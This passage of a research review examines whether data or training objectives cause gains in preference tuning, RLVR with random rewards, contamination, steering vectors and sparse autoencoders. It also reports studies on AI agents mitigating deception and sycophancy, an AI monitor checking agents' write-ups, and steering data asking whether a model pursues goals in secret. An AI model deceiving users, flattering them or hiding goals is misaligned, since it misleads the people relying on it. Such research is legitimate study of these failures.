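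1. Run SFT on the teacher's responses to 10% of the prompts. Using more prompts brought little further improvement.
2. For the other 90%, pair a teacher response with one from the student model, and have a critic (GPT-4 or Claude) choose the better one.
3. Train the student on these pairs with DPO.

The alternative was SFT alone on all the prompts. The critic scored each model on 805 instructions by comparing its responses with those of an older GPT-3 model.

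With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, GPT-4's feedback raised win rates by more than 10 points for some base models. But SFT on GPT-4's own responses matched or beat this pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, its feedback added little or nothing to SFT. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4. The value of the feedback therefore depended on the teacher, and most of the original gain is explained by the choice of teacher rather than the feedback.

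The scoring should have favoured the feedback pipeline, because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results, using the same prompt wording. It may also have favoured students that imitated the judge's style, which would help SFT on the judge's own responses. Sharma and colleagues tried three learning rates for SFT but only one for DPO, so better DPO tuning might have recovered some benefit from feedback.

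Feedback clearly helped when the critic was stronger than the teacher and the base model was capable enough. Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback than the other models did. Sharma and colleagues caution against extending their result to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a detailed answer than to write one, so their preferences can contain information that their written responses lack. A strong language model can write the better response itself, sometimes at a lower cost than judging a pair of responses.

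### Fresh responses and better responses

Sharma and colleagues used a simulation with 100 possible responses to suggest why imitation can beat feedback. The teacher's typical response ranked around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's samples improved the student, but so few of those samples were good that imitating the teacher worked better.

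On-policy methods such as PPO can reduce this problem by collecting new responses as the model improves. Standard DPO is offline, meaning it uses a fixed set of response pairs, often written by other models. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the DPO loss depends only on responses that could appear in the dataset, so two models can have the same loss and behave differently on any other responses.

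Kim and colleagues changed the training data but kept the loss the same. They first trained an 8B model on UltraFeedback with ordinary DPO. For a second version, the starting model wrote new responses and a reward model picked the best as the chosen response. For a third, the second version wrote the new responses and then continued training on them. The second version beat the first in 52.7% of comparisons. The third beat the second in 52.1% and the first in 58.6%.

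New samples can therefore improve a model without a new objective, but these figures are imprecise. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first two win rates imply that the third version should beat the first in about 54.8% of comparisons. Because the reward model had also selected the new responses for quality, and the third version had an extra round of training, the experiment does not show how much freshness alone contributed.

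Sharma and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to separating a response's quality from which model wrote it. They trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B with DPO on pairs containing either model's responses. The table gives the win rates.

| Model in training | Pairs with Llama's responses | Pairs with Mistral's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Both models scored 2.6 points higher with Mistral's responses, so neither gained extra from learning from its own. The standard errors are about 1.7 points, so even this difference could be chance. Changing the base model changed the score by 23.5 points. But the researchers sampled all the responses before DPO began, so the experiment does not test the benefit of refreshing them during training. Shenfeld and colleagues tested on-policy training, but they studied its effect on forgetting.

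The algorithm can also determine how much data quality matters. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) trained a 160-million-parameter model with DPO and with PPO on two datasets. In the high-quality dataset, the chosen response was the best of 16 samples. In the mixed dataset, half of the pairs were made the same way and half contained the better and worse of only two samples. A large "gold" reward model ranked the responses and scored the final policies.

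Over five runs, DPO scored lower with the mixed data than with the high-quality data, while PPO scored about the same with both. The effect of the data therefore depended on the algorithm. PPO's overall reward was only comparable to DPO's, so this difference doesn't make PPO the better method.

A likely explanation is that DPO makes chosen responses more probable even when they are poor and only beat something worse. PPO uses the pairs only to train its reward model, and a comparison between two poor responses can still help train that model to predict what people prefer. PPO then trains the policy on responses the policy generates.

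Morimura and colleagues then reduced DPO's weakness by filtering its training data. Before each pass through the dataset, the model writes a response to every prompt. If a reward model scores this response above the chosen one, the filter discards the preference pair. The DPO loss stays the same. With a 1.4B model, filtered DPO on mixed-quality data matched ordinary DPO on high-quality data.

Another test of the filter used a 2.8B model and a more realistic mixture, in which 25% of the responses came from the original HH-RLHF data and the SFT model generated the rest. With GPT-4o as the judge, filtering raised the trained model's win rate against the SFT model from 54.3% to 62.8% on helpfulness prompts and from 89.1% to 94.4% on harmlessness prompts. This gain comes from data selection, although the selection relied on a reward model.

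These results suggest that better samples account for part of the advantage of online methods. The size of that part is unknown because neither these experiments nor Ivison and colleagues' comparison tested the PPO and DPO objectives on the same freshly sampled responses.

### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is closely related to RLHF. A program checks each response, usually against the known answer to a maths problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Because there is no learned reward model, researchers can easily replace the reward with noise and measure how much of the gain remains.

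In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with different rewards. Before training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. They kept the training problems and settings the same for most of the rewards, but the incorrect-answer reward used only problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

| A response receives a reward if | Gain in points | Share of the correct-answer gain |
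|---|---|---|
| Its answer is correct | 29.1 | 100% |
| It gives the model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| It gives a particular incorrect answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| A coin toss says so | 21.4 | 74% |
| It puts an answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 47% |

Random rewards recovered about three-quarters of the gain, so most of it did not depend on knowing which answers were correct. But the same rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also re-tested two published methods, one that rewards the majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on others. A developer who tested a new reward only on Qwen could easily credit it with an improvement that almost any reward would produce.

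Random rewards can change a model because of how the training algorithm works. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to a problem and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If half of the responses receive a reward, their advantages are 1 and the others' are −1. When coin tosses decide the rewards, each response's advantage averages zero. Many correct responses then receive a reward, but many other correct ones receive a penalty, so a high starting accuracy does not by itself explain the gain.

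GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one update can usefully change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old value. Under random rewards, updates tend to push a token back up once its probability falls below the lower limit and back down once it rises above the upper one. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so only the upward push remains. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

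One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the use of code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of the gain came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

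The code habit explains only part of the effect. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect-answer reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. The evidence for clipping is also mixed. Without clipping, random rewards did not reproduce the improvement in the main runs, but results varied widely between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance.

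Here the gains are better credited to abilities the model had before RLVR began than to the reward. Those abilities presumably came from earlier training data, but the gains did not come from better data construction within RLVR, because the training runs with random and correct rewards used the same problems.

### Prompts and the score before training

A prompt can produce much of the same improvement without training. Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that replacing Qwen's default prompt with meaningless placeholder text raised its score by 19.4 points.

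After training, the model scored 70.8% with random rewards and 78.5% with correct ones, so the size of the reward's contribution depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

| Untrained model's prompt | Its score | Gain from random rewards | Gain from correct rewards | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 21.4 | 29.1 | 74% |
| Answer begins with the Python sentence | 64.4 | 6.4 | 14.1 | 45% |
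| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 2.0 | 9.7 | 21% |

When the best of these prompts is the baseline, random rewards add almost nothing, while correct rewards still add nearly 10 points. A weak baseline therefore makes both kinds of reward look more effective, especially random rewards.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found the same problem when they checked seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the starting score each paper reported with the model developer's official figures or with standardised evaluations. Most of the papers had significantly under-reported the starting score, and in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the correctly measured starting model. Possible causes of the low starting scores include poor answer parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures and different limits on response length. *A Sober Look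 at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which supplied some of the standardised scores, also concludes that many recent findings may be too optimistic.

This criticism is incomplete because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not re-test the trained models. A better prompt or parser might raise scores equally before and after training, leaving the gain unchanged. The table above has the same limitation, since its scores for the trained models come from the default prompt. Spurious Rewards reports that its results hold across several prompts, although the size of the gain could still vary.

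*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the template matters. Qwen's official chat template substantially lowers the accuracy of its base models before RLVR. Much of the apparent gain from RLVR only brings Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it reaches without the template, so that part of the gain depends on measuring from the lowered baseline. Training does change the model, which learns to cope with the template, but a user could get the same benefit by removing the template.

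### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen had also already seen the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, Qwen's exact completions fell to zero and its correct answers to 2%.

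These results are strong evidence of contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the training data, but they do not show that contamination caused the gain from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of each length. Correct rewards steadily improved performance on 300 held-out problems. Random rewards gave unstable and at best marginal gains, which faded as the problems became longer, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

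Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main explanation and that strong mathematical ability is not. The second conclusion is too strong, because the new test differed from MATH-500 in other ways. Its answers were often long decimals, and they replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with partial credit for close answers. A habit that helps with competition problems might not help with long calculations, even if the model had memorised neither.

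Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, are consistent with Wu and colleagues' experiment. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. If that is right, some of the gain on MATH-500 comes from leaked test data and is weak evidence about either the reward or the model's ability.

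### Replications on other models and new problems

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that neither clipping nor contamination fully explains the gains from random rewards. They derive a limit on the bias from clipping and conclude that this bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models. They propose instead that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce, so training does less damage and is more likely to help.

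Other replications differ on how general the effect is. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes reduced it. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on only two types of task. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism open in their first version but put more weight on clipping in their February 2026 revision. The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* still describes the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

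*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. It applied reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in the model's original training. The maths problems were synthetic, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation for any gains. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Random rewards produced large gains in some runs, but only once the developers had switched the original training to a curated mixture with more task-focused data.

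To separate the effect of the learner from the effect of its responses, Mao and colleagues took one version from just before this switch and one from just after. They had each version generate a set of responses, then trained both versions on each set with identical random rewards. The table shows the average accuracy gain over 16 runs.

| Source of responses | Earlier version trains | Later version trains |
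|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later version | 2.9 | 13.7 |

Both the learner and the source of the responses mattered, and the later version's responses helped more when the later version was also the learner. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for the difference between learners, because each pair received the same right and wrong answers with the same rewards. Unlike the 13.7-point average, the 4.5-point average depends mostly on one run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounts for about 4.2 of those points. The other 15 runs hardly improved on average.

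Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. In one condition, they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer in a set format. In the other, the whole prompt was random. The model's accuracy started at 20.5% in both conditions. With the instruction, its best run reached 68.5%, even though it trained without meaningful rewards. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The difference between the conditions is therefore due to the template.

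The 68.5% figure is the best of 32 runs, and identifying the best run requires a test with known answers. A developer who kept only that run would still be using information about correctness, but to select the run rather than to compute the reward.

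## How much of a steering vector's effect comes from the examples it was built from?

Researchers make the most common kind of steering vector without training, by subtracting one average of activations from another. Once they have chosen a model, a layer and a token to read, the examples fully determine the vector, but its effect is less predictable. Rewording the prompts around the examples can change the vector's direction a great deal while barely changing its average effect. A vector trained on the same examples has scored more than twice as high as one made by subtracting averages.

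### From contrast pairs to a vector

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, followed a standard recipe called contrastive activation addition:

1. Take a question with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. One question asks whether the model would say that it can pursue its goals better in secret, and offers "(A) No" and "(B) Yes".
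2. Make two copies of the question, each ending in the letter of a different answer. Assign the letters at random across the dataset, so that "A" and "B" show the behaviour equally often.
3. Run the model on both copies and record one layer's activations at the answer letter. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on separate validation questions, then used layer 13 for Llama-2-7b-Chat and layer 21 for Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat.
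4. Subtract one set of activations from the other and average over all $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, $x_i$ for a question, $y_i^+$ for the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_i^-$ for the other answer. To steer the model, the researchers add $\lambda v$ to the activations at the same layer while the model answers a new question. The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the model away from the behaviour.

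The average difference between paired examples equals the difference between the averages of the two sets, so changing how the positive and negative examples are paired leaves the steering vector $v$ unchanged. Pairing helps only because it puts the same questions in both sets, which cancels out their topics.

By the same algebra, subtracting one common mean from every activation has no effect on $v$, because the mean cancels. Subtracting each set's own mean, as contrast-consistent search does, would reduce $v$ to zero. If a researcher has only positive examples and subtracts the average activation over ordinary text, the ordinary text serves as the negative set, so this kind of mean-centring is a choice of data.

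Centring matters much more for principal components. Suppose two pairs have differences of (5, 1) and (5, −1). The mean difference is (5, 0). Standard software subtracts this mean before computing the top component, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The top component then points along (0, 1), at a right angle to the mean difference. Without centring, it would point along (1, 0). A comparison between the mean difference and the top component can therefore depend on centring, which researchers may not think to report.

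### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues built vectors from 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality, opinions or attitude to its own goals. They measured the gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two answers at seven steering strengths $\lambda$, and defined steerability as the slope of that gap against $\lambda$. For example, if the gap rises from 1 to 3 as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, steerability is 2.

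Earlier work had mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues looked at individual questions and found that the effect varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model the wrong way on almost half the questions.

The answer format explains part of this. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "B", and others when it was "A". Many also worked better when the target answer was "Yes". A vector could, for example, widen the gap in favour of the behaviour by 1 but also raise "B" by 2 relative to "A". The gap would then grow by 3 on questions where "B" is the target and shrink by 1 on questions where "A" is. The average effect would be +1, even though the gap would shrink on half of the questions.

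The examples were already balanced across letters and yes-no answers, so an imbalance did not cause these biases. A constant letter effect should cancel in a balanced average, so a more complicated effect must remain, and balancing is not enough to remove it. In some datasets the format explained much of the variation between questions, while in others most of it remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. Llama and Qwen tended to be easy to steer on the same datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.77. But each dataset supplied both the examples used to build the vector and the questions used to test it, so the correlation could mean that some datasets make better vectors, or that some behaviours are easier to change whatever the examples.

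### Seven prompt types with similar average effects

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a thesis posted to arXiv in February 2026, Braun (2025) varied the prompts while keeping the questions the same. The thesis used 36 datasets of the same kind, with 250 training questions for each vector and 500 test questions. The prompts differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. There were seven prompt types, because leaving out all three would give no contrast.

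For the same behaviour, vectors built from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The lowest values are partly due to where the activations were read. Braun read them at the answer when the prompt included one, and otherwise at the last token before the answer, when the model has not yet produced it. Among vectors from prompts that included an answer, the similarities ranged from 0.25 to 0.86.

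The average effects were much closer. Every prompt type shifted the model towards the behaviour on average, and none was consistently best. Depending on the prompt type, steering shifted the model away from the behaviour on 29% to 43% of test questions. The range across datasets was wider, from 3% to 50%. Braun concludes that reliability depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably cannot fix unreliable steering.

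This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding about answer formats, because the format biases affect which questions within a dataset respond, whereas the similarity between prompt types is in averages over whole datasets. For example, a second vector with the opposite bias to the one above would move "A" questions by 3 and "B" questions by −1. Its average would also be +1, even though it works on the questions where the first vector fails.

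Braun's data show a milder version of this pattern. Across datasets, the effects of many pairs of prompt types were correlated above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much lower, and some were negative. The prompt type therefore has little influence on how well a behaviour responds to steering overall, but a substantial influence on which inputs respond.

All seven prompt types also kept the original questions and their two-option answers, so the experiment cannshow whether the two-option format causes the biases. It is also weak evidence about the effect of better data in general. A stronger test would be to build several independent sets of questions about one behaviour and check whether the resulting vectors work equally well.

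Braun's most useful result for anyone constructing data is a way to check a dataset without steering. In datasets that steered well, the individual differences $a(x_i,y_i^+) - a(x_i,y_i^-)$ pointed in similar directions. A typical difference was about twice as long as the final vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones because the differences largely cancelled. If all the differences are about equally long, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities with the final vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

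More examples of the same kind are unlikely to help much. Most vectors built from 150 questions already had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector built from 500. The link between agreement among pairs and steerability is a correlation in one model, so it does not show that discarding the pairs that disagree would improve a vector.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Vectors can differ and still have similar effects because later layers may ignore part of what a researcher adds. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this precise. For a small push, the change in the model's logits is approximately

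$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength and the matrix $J$ records how much each logit responds to each activation. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the logits, then $Jv_0 = 0$ and

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

Adding any multiple of $v_0$ to the steering vector $v$ then leaves the output unchanged. For instance, if the logits depend only on the first of two activations, the vectors (2, 0) and (2, 5) have the same effect. So even if a vector successfully steers a model toward honesty, that doesn't prove the model represents honesty along that exact direction.

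The argument is sound under its assumptions, but it requires directions that have no effect on the later layers on any prompt, and the evidence that many exist is weak. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that, across activations from 200 prompts, only about 60 of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions varied appreciably. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can span at most 200 dimensions, so most of the 4,096 would show little variation in any model. Pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary could also still change the output.

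In their main experiment, they added a random vector of length one, at right angles to $v$, and found negligible changes in traits such as formality and politeness. If $v$ has length 10, this turns it by less than 6 degrees, so one would expect a small change.

An appendix reports a stricter test, in which the random addition was as long as $v$. On average, it changed the next-token logits by 96% as much as steering did in Qwen and 66% as much in Llama, so the altered vectors were clearly not equivalent to $v$ at the level of logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing $v$ with a random vector changed the logits even more. But replacing a vector with an equally long one at right angles moves the activations $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as adding the second vector to the first. If the model responded equally to every direction, adding would therefore change the logits about 0.71 times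 as much as replacing, and Qwen's ratios ranged from 0.67 to 0.73.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of extracting a vector from the same 50 pairs, the mean difference and the top principal component. The resulting directions had cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores they produced differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. In earlier work cited by Tan and colleagues, the two methods gave very similar directions. The results probably differ because Venkatesh and Kurapath took the component from the activations themselves and not from the paired differences, so it could have picked up topic or style.

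The similar scores are hard to interpret because the comparison measures the gap between the two vectors, not how far either one moved the model from its unsteered behaviour. Two vectors that both barely changed its behaviour would also look equivalent. The −0.54 is also less striking than it seems, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary.

Braun's prompt types are better evidence that distinct vectors can have similar average effects, although the vectors' effects on individual questions differed. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found that similarity between vectors is also a poor guide to their side effects. They built mean-difference vectors for 67 behaviours and measured how steering one behaviour changed the others. The similarity between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 23% of the variation in these changes.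 For example, steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

The examples still contribute to a steering vector's effect. Random directions changed the judged behaviour by about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, while a typical significant side effect of a vector built from examples was 0.20 to 0.25 points.

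### Six ways to use the same 144 examples

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest matched comparison of extraction methods. The benchmark tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. The researchers used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

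An AI judge rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. For each method and concept, the researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths using half of the test instructions and reported the score on the other half. They also measured detection, the chance that a method scores a text with the concept higher than one without it.

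| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Principal component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of the positive examples | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The method matters here. The linear probe and the mean difference detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference scores more than twice as high at steering. Adding a direction that separates two sets of activations doesn't necessarily change the model's output. The low scores for principal components are weak evidence about components of true contrast pairs, because neither version used matched pairs.

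ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns a direction $w$ by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \; + \; \eta \sum_{i \notin \text{top } k} |a_i|$$

The first part is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the example responses, calculated while the method adds $w$ to the activations. The second part, weighted by $\eta$, penalises $a_i$, which measures how strongly token $i$ already activates $w$, for every token outside the $k$ strongest. During training, the amount of $w$ added also depends on those $k$ tokens, so the same direction has to work for both detection and steering.

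ReFT-r1 outperforms the mean difference even with matched data, since both used the same 144 examples and each was tuned separately. A response without the concept scores zero, so an unsteered model should score close to zero. Measured from zero, the mean difference achieves about 44% of ReFT-r1's gain. But training alone isn't enough, since the vector trained only to steer used the same kind of language-modelling loss and came last. Another difference is that the researchers did not fix this vector's length, because it was hard to use when they did.

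How much of the gap to prompting ReFT-r1 closes varies by model and layer. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average, and ReFT-r1 closed 46% of the gap between the mean difference's score and that one. It closed 84% at layer 10 of the 2B model and 27% at layer 31 of the 9B model.

The data may also have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the negative ones were Gemma's ordinary responses to other instructions, which the researchers reused for every concept to save money. The two sets therefore differed in author and subject as well as in the concept, and the mean difference includes all three. Contrast pairs that differ only in the concept might narrow ReFT-r1's lead. *AxBench* did not test such pairs, so its results support the trained objective only for loosely matched examples.

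### Better labels for sparse autoencoders

*AxBench* is best known for finding that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored 0.165 on steering, below the mean difference. An SAE is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of active features. Each feature has its own direction, which can serve as a steering vector. The features need descriptions before anyone can use them, and a language model usually writes these. Wu and colleagues attributed at least part of the shortfall to poor descriptions.

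Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation by keeping existing SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and changing how they chose and labelled the features. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and matched each feature to the user-written tags of the posts on which it was active. They then removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and kept the 50 best matches.

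On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that averaged 0.615 in *AxBench*, but still below prompting. When the researchers tested 100 randomly chosen features with their original descriptions, the scores were close to those in *AxBench*, so the new test procedure is unlikely to explain the improvement. The training method for these SAEs had not changed either, which leaves the selection and labelling of features as the main explanation.

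Some of the gain probably comes from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model understands these simpler tags better. But simpler tags alone would not explain why the gap between SAEs and prompting on the concept rating mostly closed.

The selection of concepts may matter more than the labelled data. Wu and colleagues also used their labelled examples to find the best feature for each concept, which raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. They had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could drop any concept that no feature matched well. Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores therefore measure how well SAEs steer towards the concepts they capture best, which is easier than steering towards a concept a user has chosen in advance.

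## When is the objective the real cause, and when is data given too much credit?

The objective can matter even when the data stay the same, as the gap between pairwise and pointwise preference losses showed. An August 2026 study gives a stronger reason to credit the objective over the data. In it, AI agents searched for training methods and did much better when they could change the loss. Data construction can also get too much credit because a random subset sometimes does as well as a curated one.

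### Agents that search for training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce ten known failures of small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received its scores. They could not train on test questions or on a stronger model's responses.

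Each benchmark score is the share of headroom closed, where headroom is the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.7 closes 25% of its headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean across benchmarks, so it is zero if the model fails to improve on even one benchmark.

Before training, the agents had to write a short paper on each method, covering its objective, data and settings but no results. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected any that left out a detail needed to reproduce the run. Writing the paper first prevents an agent from inventing an explanation after seeing the score, but it doesn't make the explanation correct. One example was the prediction that DPO would reduce sycophancy because SFT never lowers the probability of the model's own bad answers, which could only be confirmed or refuted by testing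 both losses.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a version of the study on Anthropic's website, classifies all 1,601 proposals, which gives a rough count of the methods used. The main training method was SFT in 56% of proposals and a preference loss in 28%. Contrast pairs appeared in 55%. For most failures, the better methods did not use more training examples.

### What the agents lost without a new objective

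To separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, Chen and colleagues repeated the search on one failure, sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, under three sets of restrictions. The table shows the percentage of headroom closed by the best method from each search. The last column is calculated from the others, since the overall score is the geometric mean of three benchmarks.

| What the agents could use | Overall | Feedback on a user's work | Personal conflicts | Factual answers |
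|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, public datasets unchanged | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| SFT, any data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| SFT plus a KL term, any data | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 | 8.2 |
| No restriction | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 | 8.2 |

Adding the KL term raised the best score from 4.5% to 18.7%, which is 71% of the unrestricted result. The agents with SFT and free choice of data proposed more methods than any other group, so a lack of attempts does not explain the low SFT scores. But those agents could also have used the public datasets that gave 6.0%, so SFT with free choice of data can do at least slightly better than the 4.5% found in this one search.

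### How KL self-distillation works

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In self-distillation, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and the copy in training is the student. To reduce sycophancy, the teacher can read a plain question while the student reads the same question with the user's opinion added. The loss then compares their probabilities for every possible next token $v$:

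$$\text{KL}(T \,\|\, S) = \sum_v T(v)\log\frac{T(v)}{S(v)}$$

Suppose the teacher gives "No" a probability of 70% and "Yes" 30%, while the student, under pressure from the user, gives them 20% and 80%. The KL loss is 0.58, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. An SFT example with the answer "No" would push the student towards 100% on "No". Agents could also apply the KL term to ordinary prompts to keep the student close to the original model. This helps because the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged general abilities.

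Chen and colleagues write that SFT cannot express this objective whatever data it uses. That is too strong for the version above. If SFT trains on responses $y$ sampled from the teacher, its average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim T}\big[-\log S(y)\big] = H(T) + \text{KL}(T \,\|\, S)$$

The entropy $H(T)$ does not depend on the student, so both losses push the student in the same direction on average. But a sampled response supplies only one token at each position, while the KL loss supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary. With only 30 minutes of training, that extra information could plausibly determine the result. Other versions of self-distillation score responses that the student writes during training, and SFT on a fixed dataset cannot reproduce this.

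The remaining gain, from 18.7% to 26.4%, has more to do with the teacher. In the unrestricted search, 74% of the methods used activation steering, typically to push the teacher's activations away from sycophancy before the student learned from it. Chen and colleagues describe this as a better teacher rather than a different objective. By the definitions used here, better targets are closer to data construction. A search that kept the SFT loss but explicitly allowed responses from a steered teacher would show how much of the gain those responses can provide.

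### How far the sycophancy result extends

Scoring by geometric mean makes the objective look more important than a simple average would. SFT with free choice of data closed 37% of the headroom on feedback but almost none on the other two benchmarks, and near-zero scores pull a geometric mean down sharply. The simple average of the three benchmarks is about 13% for this search, 28% for the search with the KL term and 36% for the unrestricted search. By that measure, SFT recovers 37% of the unrestricted gain, compared with 17% under the geometric mean. The agents were selecting for the geometric mean, so a search for the highest simple average might have produced different results.

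Each restriction was tested in only one run. In a separate experiment on the same model and failure, the researchers removed tools such as internet access but left the choice of method free. After 150 methods, the four searches scored between 17.1% and 29.4%, and the researchers report that repeating a search changed its score by more than the differences among the four. At the same point, the two SFT searches had reached only 2.9% and 6.0%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between SFT and the rest, but it could explain the gap between the KL search and the unrestricted one.

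The comparison also did not use matched data, because the agents chose new data in every search. No search combined the KL term with unchanged public datasets, so the suggestion that self-generated data helps only with a suitable objective remains untested. The researchers did not run the winning methods from the restricted searches on a held-out benchmark, and they call the experiment a case study rather than a general law.

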